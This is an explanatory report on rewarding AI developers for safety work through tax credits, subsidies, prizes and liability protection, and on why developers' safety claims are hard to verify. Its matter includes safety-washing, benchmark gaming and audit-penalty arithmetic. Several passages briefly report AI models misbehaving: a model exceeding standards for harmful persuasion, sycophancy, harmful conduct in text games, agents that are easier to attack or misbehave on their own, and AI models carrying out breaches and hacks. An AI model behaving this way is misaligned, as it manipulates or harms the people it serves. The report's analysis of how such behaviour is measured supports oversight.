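# Rewarding AI developers for safety work: how reported effort can be verified

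## Which rewards exist or are proposed, and why the claims are hard to check

Rewards for AI safety work are payments or advantages that a funder gives a developer for making its AI models less dangerous. The funder may be a tax authority, an agency, a public buyer or a donor. The developer is the company that builds the models and reports on its own safety work. This work includes research on keeping models under human control, tests for dangerous abilities such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and safeguards against misuse and theft.

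Developers are free to ignore a reward, unlike a mandate backed by penalties. The legal scholar Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, considers that freedom a political advantage because a tax credit restricts nobody. But claims for rewards are hard to check because safety work takes place inside the company, on machines and models that outsiders seldom see. Most rewards would therefore depend on the developer's own report, and a developer paid for reported safety work has a reason to overstate how much it does.

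### The kinds of reward

A tax credit lets a developer subtract part of its spending from its tax bill, so the treasury pays for that part, relying on expense records. AI companies can already claim the general US research credit, which is worth up to 20 percent of qualifying expenses above a base amount, or 14 percent under a simplified method, according to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. A credit specifically for safety work is still only a proposal. The best-known version is the 25 percent credit in *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. An AI tax credit that did reach Congress as a bill would instead refund 30 percent of what companies spend on training workers to use AI, according to FedScoop's *House bill seeks AI workforce tax credits, agency-led outreach*.

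A direct subsidy is a grant or matching payment from an agency or donor, and the recipient usually has to submit a research plan and, later, accounts. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a subsidy in which developers choose safety projects to fund and the government tops up each project by an amount that grows with the square of the number of contributors. This formula favours projects that many companies value, but it also rewards a company for posing as several, so the plan includes defences against collusion and fraud.

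Customer credits go to the buyer of an AI service instead of its maker. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Usage Credit", a tax reduction of perhaps 10 percent for businesses and individuals who subscribe to services with a safety certificate. The treasury would pay for the credit, and the certificate would be the evidence of safety. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would have to earn the certificate too.

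A bounty is a payment offered in advance for finding something specific, usually a flaw that the finder can demonstrate. Software companies, including AI developers, already pay bounties for security holes, which finders prove with a demonstration that the company can repeat. A prize rewards a result that nobody has yet achieved. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) proposes reward programmes of millions or even billions of dollars for safety breakthroughs, for example in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Arbel proposes a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year.

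Liability protection rewards developers by reducing their legal risk, to the disadvantage of people who might later sue them. California has enacted a weak form of it. An early draft of the state's Senate Bill 813, which the law firm Pillsbury described as a "certification shield", gave developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if an approved private body had certified their model. A court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators later dropped the presumption, as the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The governor signed the law in September 2026, but the state has not yet recognised the standards and auditors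 on which the protection depends.

Procurement preference gives developers with evidence of safety an advantage in winning government contracts. Arbel's version, also a proposal, is an "AI Safety Charter" that would combine priority in federal purchasing with faster security clearances and access to government data. The government would decide what evidence demonstrates "safety leadership".

### What a developer can claim

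Each of these rewards attaches to a claim, and claims differ in how much a funder must see to confirm them.

An input claim is about the money, staff or computing power a developer devotes to safety work. The best-known example in AI is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team. To check whether a developer kept such a pledge, a funder would need its payroll and accounts, logs of which jobs ran on which machines, and enough information about each job to tell what it was for.

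An output claim is about work done, such as tests run, papers published or safeguards installed. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation cites press reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, its Preparedness Team, which tests for severe risks, rushed its safety evaluations to protect the company's market lead. If OpenAI had claimed a reward for running those evaluations, the claim would have been true, but to judge their quality, the funder would have needed the test plan, the model version tested, how long the testers had, and the full results, including the bad ones.

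An outcome claim is a claim that safety work has made a model or a company safer. The GPT-4o case shows how much this can differ from an output claim. According to the same account, an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own standards for harmful persuasion. To confirm an outcome claim, a funder needs a measure of the danger that the developer could not tune its model to pass, results from the model the public uses, and an estimate of how that model would have behaved without the safety work. Nobody has an accepted measure of this kind for the worst risks, so the claims that are easiest to confirm provide the least evidence about safety.

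### Why the claims resist checking

A developer knows far more about its safety work than its funder does. Its engineers know which tests they skipped, which results they left out of the report and how much of a "safety" project served a product launch. The unfavourable finding about GPT-4o came from inside OpenAI, and a funder who had paid based on the launch tests would not have known to ask for it. Self-attestation, in which the developer signs a statement that it meets a requirement, does not narrow this gap, though a prosecutor can hold the signer to the statement. Under certification, an approved outside body makes the statement instead, which narrows the gap only as far as that body can examine the developer's work. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the state's two audit laws, argued that the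 public could not expect industry to "simply grade its own homework".

Even a funder with full access would face a second obstacle, because safety work and capability work overlap. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user did not intend, and also makes it a better product. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how much this overlap affects the tests that researchers use to track safety. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability into one capability score per model, using the weighted combination that varied most across the models. Then they checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

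Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability. The correlation was 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. The computing power used in training predicted the two alignment scores about as well as capability did, so a developer could have raised them by training a larger model and reported the rise as progress in safety. Presenting capability gains or publicity as safety progress is called safety-washing. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and some safety benchmarks showed little correlation with capability. But Ren and colleagues found it hard to tell in advance which benchmarks would correlate with it, so a funder cannot identify good measures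 by reading their descriptions.

The third difficulty is that the most serious harms are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose that a careless developer has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 1 percent chance. The careless developer still has a 77 percent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, compared with 95 percent for the careful one. A funder who initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless should, after five clean years, be only about 55 percent confident that it is careful. Real risks may be lower than these invented ones, which would make a clean record even weaker evidence.

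The record of AI incidents depends partly on the developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note, uses incident reports disclosed by the leading companies to put damage from AI so far below $1 billion, with no widespread deaths. Lesser incidents happen more often and provide more information. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* refers to a series of breaches and hacks by AI models in recent months. But a developer is often the first to learn of such an incident, so rewarding developers for having few incidents would also reward them for not looking. Outcome claims are easier to check for frequent, minor errors, such as abusive replies or bad legal advice from a customer-service chatbot, because an outsider can provoke and count them.

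### Overstatement, relabelling and additionality

Overstatement means reporting more or better safety work than the developer did. A developer can invent work, report selectively (listing nine tests the model passed and omitting the tenth) or define "safety" generously. Generous definitions make relabelling easy, a form of overstatement in which the developer counts real spending as safety spending although it served another purpose. Additionality is the part of the rewarded work that the developer would not have done without the reward.

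Suppose a developer claims $100 million of safety spending under a 25 percent credit and receives $25 million. Of that $100 million, $10 million is for tests that never took place. Another $30 million paid for work on a coding product's error rate, which the company moved to the safety budget in December. The remaining $60 million paid for real safety research, but the company had already planned $45 million of it, so the public has paid $25 million for $15 million of additional work.

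An auditor with access to the records could find the invented tests. The coding project is harder to check because the money and the engineers are real, and the dispute is about their purpose. No document can settle the dispute over the $45 million, because it depends on what the company would have done in different circumstances.

Proposals use rules of thumb to avoid rewarding research that companies would have done anyway. The most common is a baseline rule, which pays only if spending exceeds an earlier year's level. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* defends this rule as a way to buy new research instead of subsidising existing research. But in a fast-growing industry, spending may exceed that level without a reward. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines which research companies have commercial reasons to do themselves, and a funder can also use this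 distinction to pay only for the rest.

### The argument over paying at all

The economic case for rewards is that the market undersupplies safety, because much of the benefit of safety research goes to people who don't pay the developer for it. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate in *Racing to Safety* that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times as much in more powerful systems as in safe ones. That ratio alone doesn't prove that companies invest too little in safety, since nobody knows the right ratio, but the unpaid benefits are a reason to expect that they do.

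Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a provider that sells access to its language model to several competing firms, each of which bears the cost when the model misbehaves in its product. The provider's safety training helps all of these firms, but the provider recovers only part of the gain when bargaining over the access fee, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Subsidies can raise investment, at public expense. Additionality is limited, however, because customer firms that also do safety training cut it back when the provider does more. As long as they do some, a modest subsidy to the provider changes who does the work without raising the total. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, so the results support subsidies only for reducing everyday errors. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, which requires that safety work can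 be reliably checked, and that is in doubt here.

Arbel argues that a credit would change what developers spend their next dollar on, even though they already have plenty of money. He points to the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which drew rich pharmaceutical companies towards rare diseases they had neglected. He also expects rewards to pay for the research that any later mandate would need, since nobody yet knows what standards to write into law.

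The political case for rewards over mandates was strongest in early 2025, when Axios reported virtually no appetite among Republicans for new rules on the AI industry. It is weaker now. *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Democrats and a smaller number of Republicans are calling for legislation, and OpenAI has asked for mandatory national requirements. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) says the measure still faces long odds because President Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules. Federal mandates are therefore held back more by the president's lack of support than by a general lack of it. California already requires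 large developers to publish their safety plans.

The main objection to rewards is that public money would go to claims nobody can test. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an early draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's article, lists the problems they concede: no widely accepted measures of safety, tax officials without the expertise to judge technical claims, and companies with strong reasons to look for loopholes. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refining them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability work. This is a fair reply to the charge that nothing can be checked, but it means paying for inputs, and verified spending may improve safety very little.

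In response to the worry about overlap, Arbel also argues that companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so it would be irrational for them to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially with their reputations at stake. This is a good argument against diversion, but it doesn't cover relabelling, because a developer can reclassify an existing project as safety work without an elaborate scheme and without giving anything up.

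Rewarding a developer for safety work can also free its other money for the race. In the theoretical model of *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), subsidizing computing power for a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival can often make the outcome worse, although a very large subsidy may help where a small one harms. The model covers the price of computing power, not payment for safety work, so it applies to rewards only to the extent that they end up as general funds. Still, it counts against Arbel's view that rewards have "little downside".

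Compliance with a mandate is also hard to verify. An official who demands evidence of reasonable precautions would face the same problems as one who grants a tax credit: the developer knows things the official does not, safety work overlaps with other work, and a clean record does not show that the developer took precautions. In either case, a false claim leaves the public with a risk it already had, but under a reward the public has also paid for the claim.

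## Choosing whether to pay for spending, work or results

A funder will probably get more of whatever it rewards, whether that is spending, work or results. It may also get less of everything else, even when every developer reports honestly.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for jobs that combine several tasks. According to *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), they proved that people in such jobs shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure.

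Suppose a safety team has 100 researcher-months a year to divide between running tests that it can publish and doing work that is hard to report. The second kind might include following up a model's odd behaviour without knowing what will turn up, or talking a product team out of a risky feature. Suppose also that each kind of work has diminishing returns, so that its value to safety is the square root of the months spent on it. An even split is then best, and produces √50 + √50, or about 14.1 units of safety. Each unit is worth $1 million to the developer commercially, so it chooses the even split without any reward.

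Now a funder offers p million dollars for each researcher-month of published tests. The developer chooses the number of test months, t, that maximises √t + √(100 − t) + pt.

| Payment per test month | Months on tests | Months on other work | Units of safety | Cost to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | $0 |
| $21,000 | 64 | 36 | 14.0 | $1.3m |
| $56,000 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 | $4.5m |
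| $199,000 | 96 | 4 | 11.8 | $19.1m |

At the highest payment, the funder spends $19.1 million and sees published testing almost double, but safety falls by 17 percent. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because the team did run the tests.

In the example, the developer already divides its time well. If it had neglected tests because bad results are embarrassing, a modest payment would improve how it divides its time, though too large a payment would make the division worse.

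The damage also depends on the team's size being fixed. Economists call two tasks substitutes when effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other, and complements when it lowers that cost (*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, 2026). When the team has only 100 months to divide between testing and other work, the two are substitutes. But if the developer could hire as many researchers as it wanted at about $71,000 a month, the $21,000 payment would raise testing from 50 months to about 100 and leave the other work at 50. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a fixed team probably better describes the first year or two of a reward. Tests and other work can also be complements, for example when a good test shows the team where to look next.

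A reward for spending avoids this distortion, because a researcher's salary is the same whether or not she can publish her work. The funder then has to decide which salaries count as safety spending.

### Two proposed tax credits

The credit proposed in Americans for Responsible Innovation's memo rewards spending but adds conditions about work. A developer would receive 25 percent of its qualifying investments if they exceeded the previous year's. It would have to publish its findings, with redactions where security required them, and maintain a public responsible scaling policy, which explains how a developer assesses the risks of its models and what it will do about them. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, would run the scheme and could consult other agencies on definitions. The credit would expire after ten years.

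Qualifying research could fall in any of eight fields: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment with human values, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. These fields are so broad that developers could legally relabel some ordinary product work as qualifying research. For example, a developer that improves how its coding assistant asks users for confirmation could call the project research on human-AI collaboration, and an examiner would struggle to dispute that.

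Haykel presents the publication condition as a simple way for third parties to assess whether the credit is producing meaningful research. It is the only outside check in the proposal, which requires neither an audit nor a signed statement from the developer. It also raises the problem of the 100 researcher-months again, because it favours work that produces papers. Research on protecting a model from theft may be among a developer's most valuable work, but outsiders can judge less of it as the developer redacts more.

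Many AI developers lose money and owe little tax. Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable, so that the treasury pays them any unused part in cash, or that they could sell it to companies that owe tax.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also propose a credit for safety research, along with incentives for buyers of secure AI products and a way to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers. Narotzki's review of their early draft lists the "verifiable safety expenditures" that would qualify: alignment research, tests against deliberate attacks, interpretability work, and training staff in secure design. These categories are narrower than the eight fields, although staff training could cover a great deal. For enforcement, the summary of the early draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), recommends requiring detailed safety documentation from every claimant, drawing on the IRS's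 experience judging research credits, and using industry benchmarks to expose safety-washing.

Taking the credit back after a serious safety failure would make a reward for spending depend partly on results, but it would probably make developers only slightly more careful. Suppose a developer has received $25 million. If it is careless and has a 5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, it expects to lose $1.25 million of the credit within a year. If it is careful and has a 1 percent chance, it expects to lose $250,000. Being careful therefore saves it an expected $1 million, but hiding a failure that has already happened can save it the full $25 million.

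### What a baseline rule pays for

The memo leaves open whether the 25 percent credit applies to all qualifying spending once a developer has passed its baseline, or only to the amount above the baseline. How well the baseline rule limits the credit to new research depends on which is used.

Suppose a developer spent $100 million on safety last year and only $95 million this year. An honest report would earn it nothing. Instead, it relabels $15 million of other work as safety and reports $110 million. The false report earns it $27.5 million if the credit covers all spending, or $2.5 million if the credit covers only the increase.

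| Spending this year, after $100m last year | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase |
|---|---|---|
| True $95m, reported as $95m | $0 | $0 |
| True $95m, reported as $110m | $27.5m | $2.5m |
| True $150m, planned without the credit | $37.5m | $12.5m |

When the credit covers all spending, most of the gain from relabelling comes from crossing the baseline. The first $5 million or so of relabelling earns $25 million, and the other $10 million earns only $2.5 million more. An honest developer gets the same bonus for crossing, so one just short of its baseline has a strong incentive to spend more on real research. But that would cost it $5 million, while moving a project between budget headings costs almost nothing.

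Paying only for the increase makes lying less profitable, but it also removes most of the reward for honest spending. An extra dollar of honest spending earns 25 cents this year but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents if the developer is still growing. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today, so the extra dollar nets about 2.3 cents, too little to change most developers' research plans.

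The moving baseline can even make a false report unprofitable. Suppose the developer's true spending recovers to $120 million next year. If it had honestly reported $95 million this year, it would earn a credit on an increase of $25 million. Because it reported $110 million, it can honestly claim an increase of only $10 million, and it loses $3.75 million of credit. That loss is worth $3.4 million today, more than the $2.5 million it gained from the false report. To keep its gain, the developer has to relabel another $15 million next year and every year after that.

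Under either reading, a developer can also earn credits by moving spending between years. If it spends $100 million every year, it never exceeds its baseline and earns nothing. If it instead alternates between $80 million and $120 million, it spends the same in total, but every second year it earns $30 million if the credit covers all spending, or $10 million if it covers only the increase.

A baseline that adjusts more slowly helps a little. If the baseline were the average of the previous three years, a developer would net 4.3 cents from an extra dollar of genuine safety spending. A baseline fixed at one past year would preserve the full 25 cents, but it would soon go out of date. A developer whose safety spending grows by 30 percent a year spends 3.7 times its starting amount after five years, and most of its credit would then pay for growth it had planned anyway. In a fast-growing industry,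 a baseline rule therefore does not provide both a strong incentive to spend more and a low bill for work that would have happened without the credit.

Haykel's worked example seems to describe a credit on all spending. An imaginary developer with $40 million of qualifying investments multiplies the whole sum by 25 percent and gets $10 million. But Haykel calls this $10 million a "tax-exempt portion" of the developer's income. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, exempting $10 million of income saves $2.1 million, or about 5 percent of the investment. A bill based on the proposal would have to settle whether the incentive covers all spending and whether it is a credit or an exemption before anyone could estimate its cost or how much fraud it would attract.

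### Subsidies, certificates and fines in economic models

Even when spending on safety work is real and additional, a credit for it helps only if the spending makes the developer safer. Economists have used models of competing developers to examine whether it does, and their answers depend heavily on what the funder can observe.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager treat computing power as the only input. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning the race, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Performance is p = BXₚ^β, where Xₚ is the computing power spent on it. The odds that the developer avoids a disaster are s = AXₛ^α p^(−θ), where Xₛ is the computing power spent on safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how quickly safety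 and performance grow with computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

If cheaper computing power leads a developer to double what it uses for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19 percent if θ is 0.5 but worsen by 16 percent if θ is 1.5. A general subsidy therefore makes everyone safer only when the extra safety work lowers the risk by more than the extra performance raises it.

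A subsidy to one developer also changes how its rivals behave. For many of the parameter values that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager tried, it was better to subsidise the developer that worried less about a disaster. The subsidy gave that developer an advantage, which relieved the pressure on it to cut corners, and its more worried rival did not cut safety much in response. A funder who rewards whichever developer has the best reputation for caution could therefore do harm.

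In this model, the funder can see how productive each developer is and what each believes about safety, and it can charge each a different price. The subsidy can backfire because the funder cannot control how a developer divides its computing power. The equations were too complex to solve exactly, so the three economists checked their claims by computer at selected values. Their results are therefore patterns within the model, not proofs.

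In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen summarises later work with the same co-authors on more targeted measures. They compared a subsidy that developers can use only for safety research, a subsidy on all spending by developers that an auditor certifies as safe enough, and a penalty for developers that fail the audit. All three did better than cheap computing power with no conditions. The subsidy for certified developers and the penalty could be significantly more cost-effective than the safety-only subsidy and produce significantly more safety.

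A likely reason is additionality, or whether the money leads to safety work that would not have happened otherwise. A developer that already planned $60 million of safety research would save $15 million under a 25 percent safety-only subsidy, and could spend the savings on capability. If the funder instead paid nothing until the developer had done $80 million of safety work, the developer would have to add $20 million of work to be paid. This advantage depends on where the funder sets the threshold, because a developer that already meets it would be paid without doing anything more.

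A safety-only subsidy requires the funder to tell safety jobs from other jobs on the same machines. The certified subsidy and the penalty work best in the model but are the hardest to carry out, because an auditor has to judge from a developer's spending plans how safe the developer will be after it gets the money. Nobody can yet do that for the most serious risks.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) compares rewards and sanctions in an earlier model of an AI race. Sanctions against unsafe developers improved safety under a wider range of conditions than rewards did, but they suppressed useful innovation when the technology was not very dangerous. Rewards for safe developers carried less of that risk, so the study favours them when nobody knows how dangerous the technology will be. Both require someone to be able to tell which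 developers were safe.

For everyday errors, Tsoy compares subsidies with audits and fines. Suppose the firms using a model want 100 units of safety training behind each product. The model's provider supplies 40, so each firm adds 60. If a subsidy brings the provider up to 70, each firm cuts back to 30 and the products are as safe as before. Requiring the provider to supply at least 70 units, and auditing it, has the same result. Either measure raises the total only when it pushes the provider's share above 100.

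A rule that each finished product must reach 120 units does raise the total. Higher fines for accidents or a subsidy to the customer firms also raise it, because both increase the amount of safety training the firms want. In Tsoy's model, then, where in the supply chain the government acts matters more than whether it pays or punishes.

The methods differ in who pays. Audits and fines need little public money but reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies increase both safety and profits at public expense, although a government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, so the regulator must be able to observe either the provider's safety training or each product's accident rate. This is a reasonable simplification for frequent, minor errors, but the size of the fines needed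 depends on how often audits catch false claims.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which a good deal of risk remains even if spending is checked perfectly. Three developers race through a period of rapid progress, each using half of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, which Gan took from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and treats as the top of a range. Requiring every developer to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety lowers the chance to 53.6 percent, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1 percent.

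Part of the difference comes from Gan's assumption of steep diminishing returns, under which five times as much computing power for safety produces safety knowledge only 1.6 times as fast. Nobody has measured these returns, so the percentages are illustrations. But the model shows a risk in rewarding safety spending, because such a reward doesn't directly reduce what each developer gains from moving faster.

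### Safety scores and general capability

A reward for results would avoid arguments about which spending counts, if the funder had a good measure of results. The obvious candidates are safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with general capability. In the examples below, a higher score means a safer model, and a positive correlation means that more capable models score as safer.

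| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding American social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
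| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

QuALITY belongs here because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A reward based on the first three benchmarks would go to developers for training larger models. A reward based on the last two would tend to go to developers of weak models, because a small model that knows little biology does well on WMDP without any safeguards. The benchmarks in the middle are less tied to capability, but Ren and colleagues point out that this does not make them good measures of safety.

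The benchmarks that correlate most closely with capability tend to test what a model knows. ETHICS, for example, tests whether a model recognises a moral problem, while MACHIAVELLI tests what the model does when bad conduct would help it win. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction only as a guide, and insist on measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability. A funder that chose to pay for conduct instead of knowledge would therefore still need to check each benchmark it used.

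The formula behind a score can matter as much as the test. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70 percent of the answers it is 70 percent sure of are right. Ren and colleagues scored language models' calibration on the same set of questions in two ways. Under a common formula called the Brier score, the results correlated 95.5 percent with accuracy. Under another, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, the correlation was 20.1 percent. The Brier score depends partly on how many answers a model gets right, so a developer could improve it without making the model any better at judging its own confidence.

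A benchmark can still be misused when its designers meant well. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose answers are in the text. The designers meant these as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias, and scores on them had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those scores as a safety measure, according to Ren and colleagues. They also say that grant applications lead to safety-washing, because researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to funders. A tax credit or prize would give developers the same reason to mislabel their work.

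Later studies of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) support the warning but also complicate it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct.

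A program that answers "unsafe" every time gets an F1 score of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.690 without reading any records. That is higher than five of the 21 models that produced usable answers, though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. A developer could therefore have earned a reward based on this score by making its model worse. Averaging the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe records would give the program only 0.5.

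AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Its main score does not distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker models in the comparison, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks. It also had the worst score of the 18 for recognising safe records in R-Judge, almost all of which it labelled unsafe. The benchmarks test different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong, but a developer that can choose which score to report can pick its best one.

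Wang and colleagues also found that how strongly a safety score correlated with capability depended on how the score was calculated. On R-Judge, average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, while accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only 0.16. They ran each model once on each benchmark, and they warn that small samples mislead. Across seven models, two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, but this apparent trade-off disappeared when they compared 18 models.

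Other recent studies conflict even on whether more capable models are safer. More capable models behaved more safely in *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through long tasks. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models will choose dangerous methods, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, reports early signs that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. According to the review, benchmarks are likely to keep producing contradictory conclusions unless researchers deliberately diversify their methods. A funder therefore cannot apply the same correction for capability to every safety score.

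### Paying by score

Suppose that a funder pays $1 million for every point a developer gains on a safety benchmark. The developer's next model gains ten points, eight of them because the model is larger. The funder has paid $10 million for two points of safety work, even though the developer made no false claims. The tax credits have the same additionality problem: they can reward spending that the developer had already planned, just as this payment rewards scaling.

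One response is to predict each model's safety score from its capability and pay only for the amount by which the actual score exceeds the prediction. That gives a developer a reason to understate capability, since a model that seems weaker needs a lower safety score to beat its prediction. A better method is for an examiner to test the same model with and without a new safeguard, and for the funder to pay for the improvement. Ren and colleagues found that researchers have often ignored norms of this kind, but a funder can make the comparison a condition of payment. The examiner would need access to both versions and some assurance that the developer had not weakened the one without the safeguard to exaggerate the improvement.

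Payment also changes how developers treat the test. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates model providers that can invest in serving their customers or in improving benchmark scores. The providers do not know exactly what each benchmark rewards, but they learn from errors in their predictions. Scores rose above what customers experienced when the benchmark gave weight to different qualities than customers did and providers had discovered that investing in the benchmark raised scores faster. The simulation concerns customer satisfaction, not safety, but both conditions are likely to hold for a safety score that earns developers money.

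Safety benchmark builders interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) knew about these problems. They named Goodhart's law, test questions leaking into training data, and saturation, where most models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Only one said he regularly updated his benchmark in response. This appears to be partly because a lack of adoption and feedback leaves builders with little incentive or money for maintenance. A funder that pays by score for the ten years of the proposed tax credit would therefore have to pay for new test questions throughout, and keep them secret from the developers it rewards.

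## Setting audit rates and penalties so that overstating does not pay

A developer can gain by overstating what it has done, whether the funder pays for spending, work or results. The temptation depends on how often the funder examines claims, how good its examiners are, and how large a penalty it charges a developer it catches.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose a developer earns R dollars from a false claim. The funder audits the claim with probability p (the audit rate), and an audit uncovers the overstatement with probability d (the detection rate), so the funder catches the developer with probability pd. A developer who is caught must repay R and pay a penalty of f times R.

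If the funder misses the overstatement, the developer ends up R better off than if it had been honest. If the funder finds it, the developer ends up fR worse off, since the repayment only puts it back where it started. Its expected gain is

(1 − pd)R − pd × fR = R[1 − pd(1 + f)].

For overstating to be unprofitable, this must be zero or less, so pd must be at least 1/(1 + f). The table gives that threshold for several penalties. It also gives the expected gain from the $27.5 million false credit in the previous section, where a developer that spent $95 million on safety relabelled another $15 million to get past a baseline of $100 million. The detection rate is 50 percent throughout.

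| What the developer pays when caught | Chance of detection needed to deter | Gain if the funder audits 1 claim in 10 | Gain if it audits every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment plus 20% | 83% | $25.9m | $11.0m |
| Repayment plus 75% | 57% | $25.1m | $3.4m |
| Three times the amount | 33% | $23.4m | −$13.8m |

When the funder audits one claim in ten, the penalty does little to deter the false claim, because the developer has only a 5 percent chance of paying it. For the penalty alone to deter it, the funder would have to charge 19 times the credit, or $522.5 million, on top of the repayment.

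The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that high fines with rare checks can deter as well as low fines with frequent checks, and cost less to run. But examiners make mistakes. If they wrongly reject one honest claim in ten, and the penalty is 19 times the credit, an honest developer with a $25 million credit can expect to lose $50 million whenever it is audited, so no sensible developer would apply. Under threefold repayment, the same error rate leads to an expected loss of $7.5 million, which is still large for a company that did nothing wrong. Examiners will make more of these mistakes when the definition of safety work is vague, so a funder with a vague definition cannot safely use severe penalties.

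A safety credit would have few claimants, perhaps a dozen or two, so the funder could examine all of them every year. The main constraint is therefore the detection rate. With enough money, the funder could hire auditors to open every file, but they would also have to work out what each project was for.

Examiners also usually find only part of an overstatement. If an examiner finds $9 million of the $15 million that the developer relabelled, the developer's reported spending falls to $101 million, which is still above the baseline. The developer loses $2.25 million of credit and keeps more than $25 million. It loses the whole credit only if the examiner finds at least $10 million. A developer can therefore protect itself against partial discovery by relabelling more than it needs to exceed the baseline.

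A funder is more likely to catch a false claim if it examines earlier years' claims together with the current one. If each false claim stays open to three yearly examinations, and each examination has a 5 percent chance of catching it, the combined chance is 14 percent. Short time limits reduce this chance. TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?* mentions a British company that had received over £335,000 of research credits for which it was ineligible. In 2025, a tribunal let the company keep the money because the tax authority had missed a two-year limit for questioning the claim.

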